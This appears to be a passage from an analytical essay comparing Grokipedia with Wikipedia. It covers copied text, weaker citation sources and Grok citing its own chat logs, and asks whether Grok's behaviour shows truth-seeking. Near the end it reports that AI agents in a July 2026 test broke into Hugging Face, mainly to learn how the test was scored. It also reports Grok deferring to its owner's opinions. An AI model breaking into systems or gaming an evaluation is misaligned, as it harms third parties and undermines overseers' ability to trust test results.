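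Much of the first version of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia, the encyclopedia it was meant to replace. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 99.8% of its articles within three days of the launch. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is connected to Wikipedia.) They found that 56% of the articles carried a notice that their content was adapted from Wikipedia. These articles had an average textual similarity to Wikipedia of 0.90, where 1 means identical passages, and the others averaged 0.77. Some articles without the notice also contained copied text, including one about an Indian power station that reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

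Articles on controversial topics had changed most, averaging 0.73, and 93% of them lacked the notice. Grok had therefore done most of its own writing on subjects where people disagree about what is true, and its choice of sources mattered most there.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| **At the launch, 2025 (Triedman and Mantzarlis)** | | |
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
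| Citations to sources they rate generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles that cite at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| **1,000 heavily edited topics, September 2026 (Mehdizadeh and colleagues)** | | |
| Citations to academic sources | about 27% | about 10% |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |

The first three rows use the judgements of Wikipedia's own editors, so to some extent they only show that Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia. But Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result with reliability scores that combine several outside ratings. They also found 42 citations to the neo-Nazi website Stormfront in Grokipedia. Most citations in both encyclopedias go to sites that neither rating system covers.

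The last two rows come from *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025). Its 2026 revision classifies nearly 600,000 citations by type of source. The share of citations to user-generated content, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as high in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, and the share to material from think tanks and campaign groups was 2.7 times as high.

The two studies seem to disagree about scholarship. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's. Different methods probably explain much of the disagreement. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work, so a scholarly book counted as academic even if the link led to Google Books or the Internet Archive. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations link to books on those two sites. Mehdizadeh and colleagues also studied a later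 version and only heavily edited topics.

Grokipedia also cites Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to Grok conversations that users had shared. In one, a user asked Grok for damaging information about Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. Grok described its results as "some solid, some speculative". Grokipedia then cited the conversation for a sentence in its article on him. LawZero's rule of storing "someone said X" separately from X is meant to prevent remarks from being treated as facts in this way. The same family of models produced both Grok's answer and the article, so the citation added no independent evidence.

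None of these figures measures how many of the statements are true, since a blog can be right where a journal is wrong. The journalist Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, calls the encyclopedia error-ridden after looking at its articles about him, but he also credits it with finding details in obscure parts of the internet. Grokipedia may also have improved Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, in which those with a counterpart on Grokipedia afterwards received more human edits, especially where the two articles differed more. A second archive seems to be most useful for finding errors if it isn't a copy of the first.

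### What this evidence can show

Marchal and colleagues call an AI system an epistemic agent if it pursues knowledge without sustained human input and shapes what people know. As a chatbot, Grok does little to pursue knowledge on its own, since it waits for a question, answers it and stops, but it clearly shapes what people know. Its prompt mentions truth-seeking, but those words are part of the text it responds to and don't assign a number to every possible outcome, as a utility function does.

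Grok consulted Musk when a question used "you" and a wider range of sources when it used "one". An agent whose utility was knowledge would have no reason to do this unless the two wordings asked for different facts. Grok's failures are therefore evidence of how hard it is to specify truth-seeking in words and to train a model to do it, but they provide almost no evidence about how Orseau's agent would behave, or about Musk's argument that such an agent would protect people because they are interesting.

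The record is limited even as evidence about training, because xAI changed the model, the prompt, the training data and the search tools over the same period, and outsiders saw only some of these changes. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same data, reward only one for truth-seeking, and compare them on questions whose answers the graders did not know.

AI agents sometimes go to great lengths to get information, but usually to serve another goal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. The evaluation organisation METR judged that the agents did so mainly to learn how the test was being scored.

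If a future Grok answered every test question correctly and ignored its owner's opinions, users would have good reason to rely on it for similar questions, but even then they could not infer which goal it had learned.
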